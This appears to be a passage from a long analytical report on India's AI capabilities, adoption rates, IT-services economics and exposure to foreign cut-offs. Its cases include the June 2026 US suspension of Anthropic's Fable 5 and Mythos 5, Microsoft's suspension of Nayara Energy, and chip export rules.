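Companies use Sarvam's smaller model to build voice agents through a service called Samvaad, and the larger model runs Indus, an assistant for office work. Sarvam is aiming at banks and government departments, which often want to keep their data on their own machines. It also offers them Prism, a model built on Sarvam 105B that makes decisions in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. A product in use is better evidence of a model's value than a test score, though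 it doesn't show how many people rely on the product.

Several other Indian projects do quite different things, so ranking them by parameters makes little sense. According to PIB, the work of the 12 start-ups that the government had chosen by February included speech recognition, video, 3D images for online shops, engineering simulations and medical diagnosis. A good speech model can be very small and still matter a great deal to someone who can't read.

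### Indian developers want larger models too

The government's planned models were at or above the top of the 20 to 50 billion parameter range that Vaishnaw gave on the panel. In his Davos interview, he said that the 12 models under development had between 50 and 120 billion parameters.

In July, Sarvam announced new models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, sizes on either side of the 20 to 50 billion range, for companies that want to adapt a model to their own needs, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). It also sells access to open-weight models from other developers, including foreign ones. Critics said this strayed from Sarvam's purpose of building Indian models. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that many Indian companies need fast responses and data that stays in the country, whoever built the model.

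Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that, the same summer, Sarvam announced plans to train a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what its global rivals do. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up at least 500 GB and need six RTX Pro 6000s. Sarvam has limited money, so it probably wouldn't build a model 20 times the size of Vaishnaw's upper limit if it thought smaller ones could do nearly all the work worth paying for.

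## How widely is AI used in India, and can India supply AI services to the world?

India probably has more AI users than any country except China, but the share of Indians who use AI is close to the world average. Its IT industry already sells services all over the world, but AI work brought in only about 3 or 4% of its revenue in the financial year to March 2026. Vaishnaw's forecast that India would "probably be the biggest supplier of services to the world" therefore depends on how much the industry can expand its AI work.

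### How many Indians use AI?

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. India's share was 15.7% in the second half of 2025, up from 14.2% in the first half, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption, Microsoft study highlights key trends* (2026). The world figure was 16.3%. (BOOM's *India Stands 63rd Among 147 Countries In AI Adoption* puts India one place higher.)

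| Country | Share using AI, second half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15.7% | 985 million | 155 million |
| United States | 28.3% | 220 million | 62 million |
| France | 44.0% | 42 million | 18 million |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 4.3 million | 2.6 million |

The populations are approximate, and the last column multiplies them by Microsoft's shares. India had about two and a half times as many users as the United States, although Americans were nearly twice as likely to use AI. China's share was higher than India's and its working-age population is about the same size, so it probably had slightly more users.

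India's share has surely risen since. If it kept pace with the rest of the global South, it was about 18% by mid-2026. That would still be far below the 30.2% that put Italy in 25th place in March.

Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. These adjustments matter a lot in India, where most people go online with an Android phone rather than a Windows computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also cautions that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, so India and China could easily rank in the opposite order.

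Figures from the AI companies show the same contrast between totals and rates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, its second-largest market after the United States. Those users make up about 7% of India's population.

Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 shows a sharper contrast. India accounted for 7.2% of Claude use, second to the United States with 21.6%. Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population in the places where Claude is available. The result was 0.27 for India and 3.62 for the United States, so use per working-age person was about 13 times as high in the United States. Software work made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests Indian use is concentrated among programmers.

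Low prices have helped raise the number of AI users in India. Indians pay about 9 cents for a gigabyte of mobile data, among the lowest rates in the world, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption*. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google and Perplexity gave away subscriptions through Indian phone companies. Some users may leave or go back to the basic version when the offers run out.

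A Boston Consulting Group survey gives a much higher figure, with 92% of Indian workers saying they used AI regularly, compared with 64% of Americans (Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026)). India's workforce is roughly 600 million people, many of them farmers and labourers. If 92% of them used AI, India would have about 550 million users at work alone, more than three times Microsoft's estimate for the whole working-age population. The survey result can therefore only apply to the kind of employee that consulting firms survey, not to the workforce as a whole.

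Within that group, Indians do seem to be enthusiastic. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) describes another Microsoft study, in which 32% of India's AI users used AI agents for multi-step tasks, the highest share of any country and twice the global average.

### The gap between north and south

The 25% and 14% that Smith quoted at Davos are rounded from 24.7% and 14.1% in Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. Both have risen since. The table adds figures for the first quarter of 2026, from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and for the second quarter, from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

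| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Smith was right that the gap in AI use between north and south was widening, and it has kept widening, but only in percentage points. Use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both, and people in the north are still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

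Much of the difference in AI use between the north and the south comes from internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the north and 65.7% in the south have it. Dividing the early 2026 figures by these shares gives roughly 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the north and 23 in the south, a ratio of 1.3. Cheaper connections might therefore do more for AI use in poor countries than any AI policy. Microsoft also credits AI's better performance in Asian languages for part of the recent growth in South Korea and Japan, which is encouraging for a country with as many languages as India.

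### Do 87% of Indian enterprises use AI?

The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 paper states that "87% of enterprises are actively using AI solutions". It cites the AI Adoption Index from Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, but the index doesn't support that wording.

Nasscom and the accounting firm EY surveyed 500 companies in seven sectors for the 2024 edition. They scored each company's AI maturity out of 4, on criteria such as strategy, data and staff, and sorted the companies into four stages: Explorer, Enthusiast, Expert and Evangelist. Nasscom explains that the 87% is the share in the two middle stages. W.Media's *Marginal improvement in India’s AI adoption maturity* (2025) gives the share of Experts as 45%, which leaves 42% as Enthusiasts.

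An Enthusiast may not be using AI much. In the 2022 edition, EY rated healthcare as an Enthusiast sector even though 47% of the healthcare companies surveyed had yet to begin any planned AI work. The 87% also leaves out the Evangelists, the most advanced companies, which a count of AI users would have to include. The bureau made a smaller mistake in dating the average score of 2.45 to December 2025. According to Nasscom, that was the 2022 score, and the 2024 score was 2.47.

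Other surveys of Indian firms give very different answers.

| Survey or source | Firms covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasscom and EY, 2024 | 500 companies in seven sectors | A middle stage of AI maturity | 87% |
| Two Indian business bodies, 2026 | Micro, small and medium-sized firms | Using AI tools | 65.8% |
| IMF | Indian firms | Using "some form of AI" | Nearly 60% |
| World Bank, 2026 | Registered firms with five or more employees | Using AI | 23.4% |
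| World Bank, 2026 | The same | Paying for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% |

The World Bank's figures are the best guide to ordinary firms, and World Bank (2026) evidently describes the survey behind them. Interviewers telephoned 1,355 businesses in seven languages in March and April 2026, and the World Bank weighted the answers to represent registered firms across manufacturing, construction, trade, transport and several services. The survey left out banks, which use a good deal of AI. It also left out farms, unregistered businesses and the smallest shops, which use very little and employ most Indians. The share of all Indian businesses that use AI must therefore be well below 23.4%.

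Indian and American firms differ most in whether they pay for AI. Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reports that 42.7% of American firms use AI and 23.1% pay for it, so more than half of the American users pay, compared with about one in seven in India. A free chatbot can be very useful to a small business, but a firm that has built AI into its accounts or production line nearly always pays somebody for it. The World Bank's adoption index, which covers purchases, advanced applications and use in core business functions, gives India 0.27 and the United States 0.85.

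A study by the Confederation of Indian Industry and the Indian School of Business found a similar pattern among small firms. Two-thirds use AI tools, but only 21% use custom software or software that manages their stock, orders and accounts (Business Standard, *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software*, 2026). Most of the firms using AI must therefore lack such a system to connect it to.

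ETV Bharat reports the IMF's figure, along with the comment that it is "well above global averages". The figure may come from an IBM survey, which found that 59% of Indian companies with more than 1,000 employees were using AI. If so, the IMF was generous to India in applying a figure for large companies to firms in general.

The choice of firms can explain nearly all of this disagreement. The World Bank's *How AI travels*, a study of emerging markets, found that 64% of "digital" firms used AI but only 16% of the others. At those rates, an accurate survey would show 23% of firms using AI if 15% of the firms surveyed were digital, and 59% if 90% were.

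### Training 10 million people

YUVA AI for All, the programme Vaishnaw mentioned at Davos, is a free online course in 11 Indian languages. It takes about four and a half hours and is meant to teach 10 million people the basics of AI. A course of that length can teach people to use a chatbot sensibly and to doubt some of its answers, but it cannot train engineers.

The government has published its target for the course, but PIB's February paper doesn't give the number of people who had finished it. The paper does give figures for related schemes. One for schools had enrolled 134,000 students and teachers by December 2025, and a platform for professionals had 2.5 million registered learners, though its courses also cover cloud computing and other subjects. The government was also supporting 13,500 students in AI-related work, including 500 doctoral students. These figures count people who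 signed up or received support, and don't measure whether anyone does their job better afterwards.

The target of 10 million places is a sensible size. The World Bank estimates that 14% of Indian workers, about 84 million people, are in jobs where AI could complement their work and make them more productive, according to Business Today's *Around 75% of firms in India are still not using artificial intelligence* (2026). The places would cover about one in eight of these workers, provided they all went to people in this group.

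### How Indian IT firms earn their money

India's large IT firms, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and HCLTech, write and maintain software for other companies, mostly in America and Europe. They hire graduates in India at Indian salaries and charge clients in dollars, at rates below those of Western staff. They bill some contracts by the hour and others at a fixed price for a project or for several years of maintenance. Under both kinds of contract, revenue has historically grown roughly in line with the number of employees.

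AI threatens that arrangement because it reduces the hours a job takes. Suppose a client pays by the hour for 100 engineers, and AI lets each of them do 25% more. Eighty can now do the same work, and the supplier's revenue falls by 20%.

A fixed-price contract delays the supplier's loss from AI until renewal. Suppose the contract is worth $10 million a year and staff cost $7 million, so the profit is $3 million. If AI cuts the staff cost by a fifth, to $5.6 million, the profit rises to $4.4 million. But at renewal the client, who also knows about AI, asks for 20% off. The supplier's revenue then falls to $8 million and its profit to $2.4 million. Its profit margin is still 30%, as it was before AI, but it makes $600,000 less a year and needs to find more work to recover.

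Whether it finds that work depends on how much more software clients buy when software gets cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant:

new revenue / old revenue = (new price / old price)^(1 − e)

A 20% price cut raises revenue by 12% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but lowers it by 11% if the elasticity is 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, revenue doesn't change.

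There are good reasons to expect strong demand. Most large companies have old systems that they want to replace but previously couldn't afford to. They also need people to connect AI models to their data, test the results and change how their staff work, which is the job Vaishnaw described on the panel. Microsoft points out that US employment of software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record 2.2 million, as AI coding tools spread. But growth had slowed to about 4% by March 2026, and companies that find programming cheaper may do more of it with their own staff.

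Demand for simpler services looks less elastic. A bank doesn't want twice as many customer calls because each one costs half as much. At Davos, Georgieva gave the example of the IMF, which had cut its translation and interpretation staff from 200 to 50 because of AI. The World Bank has warned that AI could close off a route into the Indian middle class by threatening call-centre jobs and entry-level work in software, finance and business services, according to IANS (2026).

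### The largest firms in 2026

In January 2026, TCS said its AI services were bringing in $1.8 billion a year, about 6% of its revenue. Infosys put its share at 5.5% in February, and HCLTech's figure for what it calls advanced AI was about 4%. Nasscom put AI revenue for the whole industry at $10 billion to $12 billion in the financial year to March, out of total revenue of roughly $315 billion. Each company decides what counts as AI work, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, and each has a reason to define it broadly.

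TCS's AI revenue grew by about 17% in one quarter, while its total revenue grew by less than 1%. Some of the AI work must therefore have replaced other work or been existing work relabelled as AI.

TCS had about 608,000 employees in March 2025 and 582,000 in December. In July it announced 12,000 job cuts, which its chief executive attributed to a skills mismatch, not AI. Infosys kept growing, adding about 5,000 people in the last quarter of 2025. Pricing is harder to observe than headcount because contracts are private, but clients now commonly ask for a share of the savings from AI when they renew.

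On 30 January Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork tool do legal, sales and other office work. This alarmed investors, and on 4 February the Nifty IT index, which tracks the shares of India's largest IT companies, fell by almost 6%, its worst day since March 2020. The fall shows that investors did not expect Vaishnaw's forecast to come true easily, though they may be wrong.

Foreign companies' own offices in India, known as global capability centres, have done much better. They employed 1.9 million people in 2024 and 2.36 million in 2025, according to Basu, who cautions that these figures cover professional staff in general, not AI jobs specifically. The centres do technology, finance and research work for their parent companies. Their growth helps Indian engineers and exports, but some of it probably comes at the expense of firms like TCS. As with chip design, the parent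 companies own what the engineers produce.

The forecast that India will become the biggest supplier is plausible if that means having the most people installing and maintaining AI for foreign businesses, and India may be there already. It is much less likely to earn the most money. Accenture, a rival based in Dublin, reported $2.7 billion of revenue from advanced AI in the year to August 2025, 50% more than the annual rate TCS announced five months later, although more than 300,000 of Accenture's staff work in India. American companies that sell access to models earn far more than either. Vaishnaw told the panel that the government wanted the IT industry to pivot "in a very systematic way" towards AI services, so he seems to know that the industry can't rely on its present business.

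### Should a country be judged by diffusion?

Vaishnaw wanted the panel to judge countries by what they get out of AI, and there is good historical support for this. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have pulled ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain around 1900 partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could use machinery in every trade, while Germany led in much of the science.

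The World Bank's advice to India follows similar reasoning. Its senior economist Vincent Belinga recommends using existing applications more widely across the economy and investing only selectively in advanced models, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). NDTV reports the same preference for small, cheap systems suited to local languages and needs.

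Some of those systems are already useful in detecting tuberculosis. IANS describes one that analyses a person's cough and correctly flagged nine out of ten people who needed a confirmatory test, though its usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags. In Maharashtra, a government assessment found that software read chest X-rays for the disease more accurately and more cheaply than radiologists. A village clinic benefits just as much from such software whether or not the developer also owns a frontier model.

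Even on diffusion, the test Vaishnaw chose, India is in the first group only if one counts total users rather than the rate of use. On Microsoft's measure, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway lead the world, the United States is 21st, and India is in the sixties. Georgieva's remark that AI is "not so relevant" where it doesn't change the economy also supports comparing rates, since 155 million users change a country of 1.45 billion less than they would a smaller one.

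A more general objection is that a country can use AI widely without having much power over it. India's Economic Survey, in a chapter titled *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, notes that the use of AI tools can be widespread while the frontier "remains highly concentrated" in a few firms with enough capital, computing, data and energy. Those firms decide what the models can do and what they cost, and they get the newest ones first. AI is advancing fast enough that a few months' head start could be worth a great deal in drug research or in software, which is India's largest technology export.

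Diffusion is a better test than capability of whether AI is improving people's lives. But Bremmer had asked Vaishnaw how freely India could act between the United States and China, which depends partly on whether India can shape the technology or bargain over it. Capability is the better test of that, and the number of Indians who use ChatGPT is weak evidence of it because an American company runs the service.

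## Could another country cut India off from AI?

Bremmer asked Vaishnaw whether India must align itself with the United States or China, or could act independently. Vaishnaw said that if the owner of a very large model wanted to switch it off, his answer would be "Fair, switch it off", because India has its own models for 95% of the work it needs.

No country could cut India off from AI altogether, because Indians already have tens of thousands of GPUs and copies of many models within the country. But the United States can withdraw the strongest models, and did so in June 2026, less than five months after the Davos panel. The harm from a cut-off would depend on what the other country withheld.

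| What India gets from abroad | What a cut-off would stop | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models, which run on the supplier's machines | The service, at once | Models on machines that Indians control |
| Office software and cloud services | Email, files and business systems, at once | Indian software, and any data with a copy in India |
| Chips | New purchases | Chips already in India |
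| Downloadable models | New releases | Every copy already in India |

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few selected organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it in a letter.

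The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall the model, but complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order wasn't aimed at India, but it showed that Bremmer's worry was realistic. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used what some called a "kill switch".

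India coped with the shutdown, as Vaishnaw had said it would. It lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could go back to an older Claude. Some developers elsewhere left Claude altogether. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to China's DeepSeek. Chinese models also took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. So a company can replace a hosted model quickly, but these replacements were American or Chinese, and Vaishnaw's argument was about Indian models.

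A cut-off aimed only at India would be easier to carry out, because companies already decide which countries they serve, whereas Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and said that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the next order without shutting out Americans, so Washington would have less to lose by giving it.

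Running the models in India doesn't solve this problem. Amazon's Indian data centres now run Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* (2026). This helps banks and other regulated companies that want to process their data inside the country. But the June order depended on who the user was, so hosting the models in Mumbai would have made no difference. Anthropic and Amazon are also American companies, so they have to obey American law.

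On a rough estimate, India has the hardware to run a basic replacement for American chatbots if they all stopped working. If 2% of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users in India turned to the replacement at the same moment, it would have to serve 2 million people. If one GPU running a small model can serve about 200 people at once, that would take 10,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of those in the government's scheme. Somebody would still have to set up the replacement quickly, and its answers to harder questions would be worse.

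### The refinery that lost its email

Near the end of the Davos panel, Pranjal Sharma, an Indian columnist, asked about the "weaponization" of digital platforms. He mentioned an Indian company whose "digital footprint was switched off within seconds", but didn't name it. He also mentioned two judges of the International Court of Justice, but probably meant the International Criminal Court, some of whose judges are under American sanctions.

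The company was almost certainly Nayara Energy, which owns a large oil refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the refinery as part of its measures against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara (WorldECR, 2025).

Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice on 28 July. Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and allowed Nayara to return if it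 happened again, according to Rediff (2025).

Nayara, an Indian company working in India, lost the services of Microsoft, an American company, because of European sanctions. India had not imposed the sanctions, and the United States had not ordered the suspension. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European rules. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was committed to its customers in India and was still in discussions with the European Union, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

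Bremmer passed Sharma's question to Smith, whose company, Microsoft, had cut Nayara off six months earlier. Smith didn't mention the case. He agreed that countries that depend on technology risk having it turned off, and said governments should make agreements to take this "off the table". He contrasted a cutoff with tariffs, which raise prices but leave goods on sale. He said Microsoft was working with India to provide "assurance of supply", and he expected more local control, suppliers and partnerships.

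An agreement between governments would help more than a company's promise. Microsoft could reverse its decision on Nayara because the dispute was partly over how to read European law and an Indian court was about to hear it. Anthropic did not have that freedom in June. If Washington orders an American company to stop serving Indians, an Indian judge can award damages but can't easily restore the service.

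This kind of dependence also has little to do with the size of AI models. A refinery that loses its email and files needs different office software, and even an excellent Indian chatbot wouldn't be a substitute. Vaishnaw seems to have understood this, because in September 2025 he announced he was moving his own documents and spreadsheets to Zoho, an Indian software company.

### Chips and downloaded models

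Vaishnaw told the panel that India wouldn't have to depend on any one country for hardware. He said ordinary processors are widely available and companies in many countries are designing their own AI chips. Ordinary processors are enough for light use of small models, but India still needs advanced chips to train models or serve millions of people, and nearly all of its GPUs come from American companies.

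The variety of chip designers also protects India less than it seems to. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. American export rules can cover chips made in other countries if the manufacturer uses American software or equipment, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do.

In 2025 the United States came close to limiting how many advanced AI chips India could buy. That January, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and some others could buy almost none. India was in the middle group, where most countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total through the end of 2027. Small orders didn't count towards the limit, and approved companies could buy more. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before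 companies had to start complying.

A year before Davos, the American government had put India in a second group. That grouping mattered much more in practice than Bremmer's because it limited imports. Not all of the 45,000 GPUs in India's shared scheme are as powerful as an H100, but private data centres have others, so Indian buyers might well have been near the limit by now.

The older American rules that remained in force required licences for China and several dozen other countries, but not for India. Indian companies have kept buying American chips, and officials plan to add more GPUs to the scheme, so they presumably expect to be able to get them. Still, the 2025 rule shows that Washington can limit chip sales to India by regulation, without passing a new law, even if India has done nothing wrong.

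A ban on new GPU sales would affect India slowly. The GPUs already in the country would keep running for years, and companies could use them more fully, since part of the shared pool seems to be idle. But the chips would wear out, and newer ones elsewhere would do more work for the same electricity. India couldn't make replacements, because its first large chip factory will make much older kinds of chip.

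Downloadable models are the safest of the four. Once an Indian company has copied a model's parameters onto its own machines, the developer can't withdraw them, and using them sends no data abroad. Vaishnaw said in January 2025 that India would put DeepSeek's downloadable models on Indian servers, although the government had banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020.

A copy can't improve by itself, however. A country cut off from new releases would have missed the large improvement in Alibaba's small Qwen model between April and August 2026. Chinese companies publish their models because it suits them, and they or their government could decide to stop. India would then have to improve the old copies itself. Sarvam's engineers have the experience to do this, but they would need GPUs.

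### The wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations an earlier version of Mythos to help them protect important software. India's experience with the programme shows how a supplier can have power over a country without threatening anybody.

Reports differ on when Indian organisations first got access to Mythos. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that both government agencies and private companies had access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) described them as a small number of organisations whose names were secret. The American order came six days after Rediff's report. Washington began to relax it on 26 June, and a set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Anthropic said it was still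 working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, said India was still talking to the Americans about joining Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the June reports. Perhaps the first Indian users were mostly companies, or the order had interrupted the arrangement.

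Krishnan added that India had begun testing its critical systems with the models already available to it, which could do about 60 to 70% of the job. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, said instead that these models offered about 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. The first claim is easier to believe because Krishnan could judge how much of the testing the models could do.

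On either reading, the figure is well below Vaishnaw's 95%. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since protecting a country's computer systems is harder than most work. But a government can't leave a third of that work undone. Krishnan's figure also covered all the models India could get, including foreign ones.

CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos in early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). This was four months after Krishnan's remarks and about seven months after the programme started. Ministry sources said the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". India ended 2026 with access to one of the most restricted models in the world, but only after a foreign company and, it seems, a foreign government had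 agreed.

### Pax Silica and the question of alignment

On 20 February, exactly a month after Vaishnaw's exchange with Bremmer, India joined Pax Silica, an American alliance of countries that want secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and the other things AI needs. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among its ten founding signatories. Krishnan signed for India during the AI summit in Delhi, and Vaishnaw attended. India and the United States signed a separate statement on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

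Roy's *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026) treated India's signing of the Pax Silica declaration as part of a wider improvement in relations with the United States. Odisha Bytes' *India Signs Pax Silica Declaration, Joins US-Led Tech And Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026) reported that the American side said at the ceremony, "we say no to weaponised dependency".

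Less than four months later, the American order on Fable 5 made no exception for Pax Silica's members. Indians lost access along with Japanese, British and Chinese users. Krishnan met Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, on 24 June to discuss "trusted supply chains", according to *MeitY Secretary Krishnan, US's Helberg discuss semiconductors, AI and supply chains* (2026). Fable 5 was still switched off that day. Membership gives India a regular chance to raise such problems and may make future limits on chips less likely, but it didn't provide the assured supply Smith had talked about.

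India's choices since Davos suggest Bremmer was right that it has to think about alignment "to a degree". It has moved closer to Washington on chips and minerals, but it also uses Chinese open-weight models, trains its own and remains in BRICS with China. On the panel, Al-Falih called a similar Saudi policy "optionality". Saudi Arabia invests with American, Chinese, Japanese and Korean companies because nobody knows who will lead in four or five years. This approach works well for models, which many companies offer, but less well for advanced chips, where buyers have few alternatives to American designs.

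### What Vaishnaw and his officials say now

Vaishnaw was more cautious at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum on 14 October than he had been at Davos. "Technology is always a global value chain," he said, and India wanted to be "deeply embedded" in it (Aryan, 2026, *India pitching itself as trusted global supply-chain partner*). He said India would have to decide which products to keep depending on others for, keep reviewing its partners, and work with like-minded countries. He also said that dependence on one country or company must not weaken India's resilience (Rediff, 2026, *India Builds Resilience Amidst Global Tech And Financial Turbulence*).

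The chemicals, gases and other materials needed to make chips come from a small number of countries that spent decades learning to produce them, and he called India's dependence on critical materials one of its biggest vulnerabilities, according to Prokerala's *India must build critical materials ecosystem for chip industry* (2026). This differs from his "switch it off" remark at Davos, but the two positions are compatible, since he was talking about models at Davos and mostly about manufacturing in October.

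Chuck Robbins, the head of the American networking company Cisco, told the same forum that few countries think they can do everything in AI themselves. He said that by the time a country has built its own version of a product, it is probably obsolete. Cisco would benefit if those countries bought from it instead, but his point about speed is a good one.

Krishnan had gone further in September, when he proposed a strategy of "Mutually Assured Disruption", according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The name is a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. He thought it unrealistic for India to make every component. He argued that it should instead become indispensable in a few important parts of the supply chain, so that anyone who cut India off would suffer too, and build enough capacity to keep going if it were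 cut off.

India would struggle to find something it could withhold. Its engineers design chips for American companies and maintain the computer systems of Western banks. Suddenly stopping that work would cause chaos, but it would also wreck India's largest technology export, so the threat would be believable only in an extreme crisis.

### How much power does a foreign supplier have?

Those who agree with Vaishnaw argue that a supplier has power only over a customer who has no other supplier. After the June order, Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar warned Indians not to confuse access to AI with ownership, according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reported proposals for a national fund of ₹500 billion (about $5.5 billion) a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.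 Others wanted India to concentrate on small models, according to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026).

Kumar has models to sell, but his distinction is sound. It also applies to Sarvam, which owns its models but trained them on American GPUs. Outlook Business reported that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group's parent company, instead wanted India to concentrate on applications. Their approach leaves Indian companies dependent on other people's models, though a well-built application can switch between them.

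The speed of that switch can matter as much as the quality of the replacement. Suppose a foreign model earns an Indian bank ₹100 million a year, and an Indian model would earn it ₹90 million. If the bank loses access to the foreign model and needs a month and ₹5 million to install the Indian one, it earns ₹82.5 million over the remaining eleven months, or ₹77.5 million after the cost of switching, so it loses ₹22.5 million for the year. A bank that had already paid to install and test the Indian model would lose only ₹10 million. Vaishnaw's bouquet of models therefore protects companies much better if they have prepared to use it in advance.

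The opposing argument is that a foreign government can influence India by restricting only part of its access to AI. It can delay the newest model by six months or limit the number of chips, and India's rivals will use that time to get ahead. Good domestic models offer little protection, because India needs foreign chips to improve them.

America's power to cut India off also has limits. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the June shutdown showed how quickly customers can switch to Chinese competitors. Each time the United States cuts off friendly countries, it gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. A long and complete ban on India would therefore be expensive for the United States, and it seems unlikely while the two countries are on good terms.

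Vaishnaw was right that switching off one large model wouldn't bring India to a halt. But his broader claim that such models bring no geopolitical power is much harder to defend now that his own ministry has spent months asking for access to one.
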